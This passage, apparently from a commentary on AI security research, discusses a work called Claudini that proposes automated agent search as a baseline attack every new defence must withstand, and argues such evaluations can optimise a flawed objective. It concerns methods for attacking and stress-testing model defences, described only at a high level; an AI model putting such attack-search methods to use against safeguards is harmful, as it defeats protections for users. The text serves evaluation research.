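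*Claudini* argues that every new defence should, at a minimum, have to withstand this kind of automated search. That is reasonable, and far cheaper than recruiting 500 people. But the researchers gave the agents the objective and asked them only to find a better way to optimise it. Many of the failures that Tramèr and colleagues found were in the objective itself, and in those cases a stronger optimiser would only have optimised the wrong objective more efficiently. An automated evaluation of a new defence must also let the agent question the loss it is given, and score every result on the intact model.
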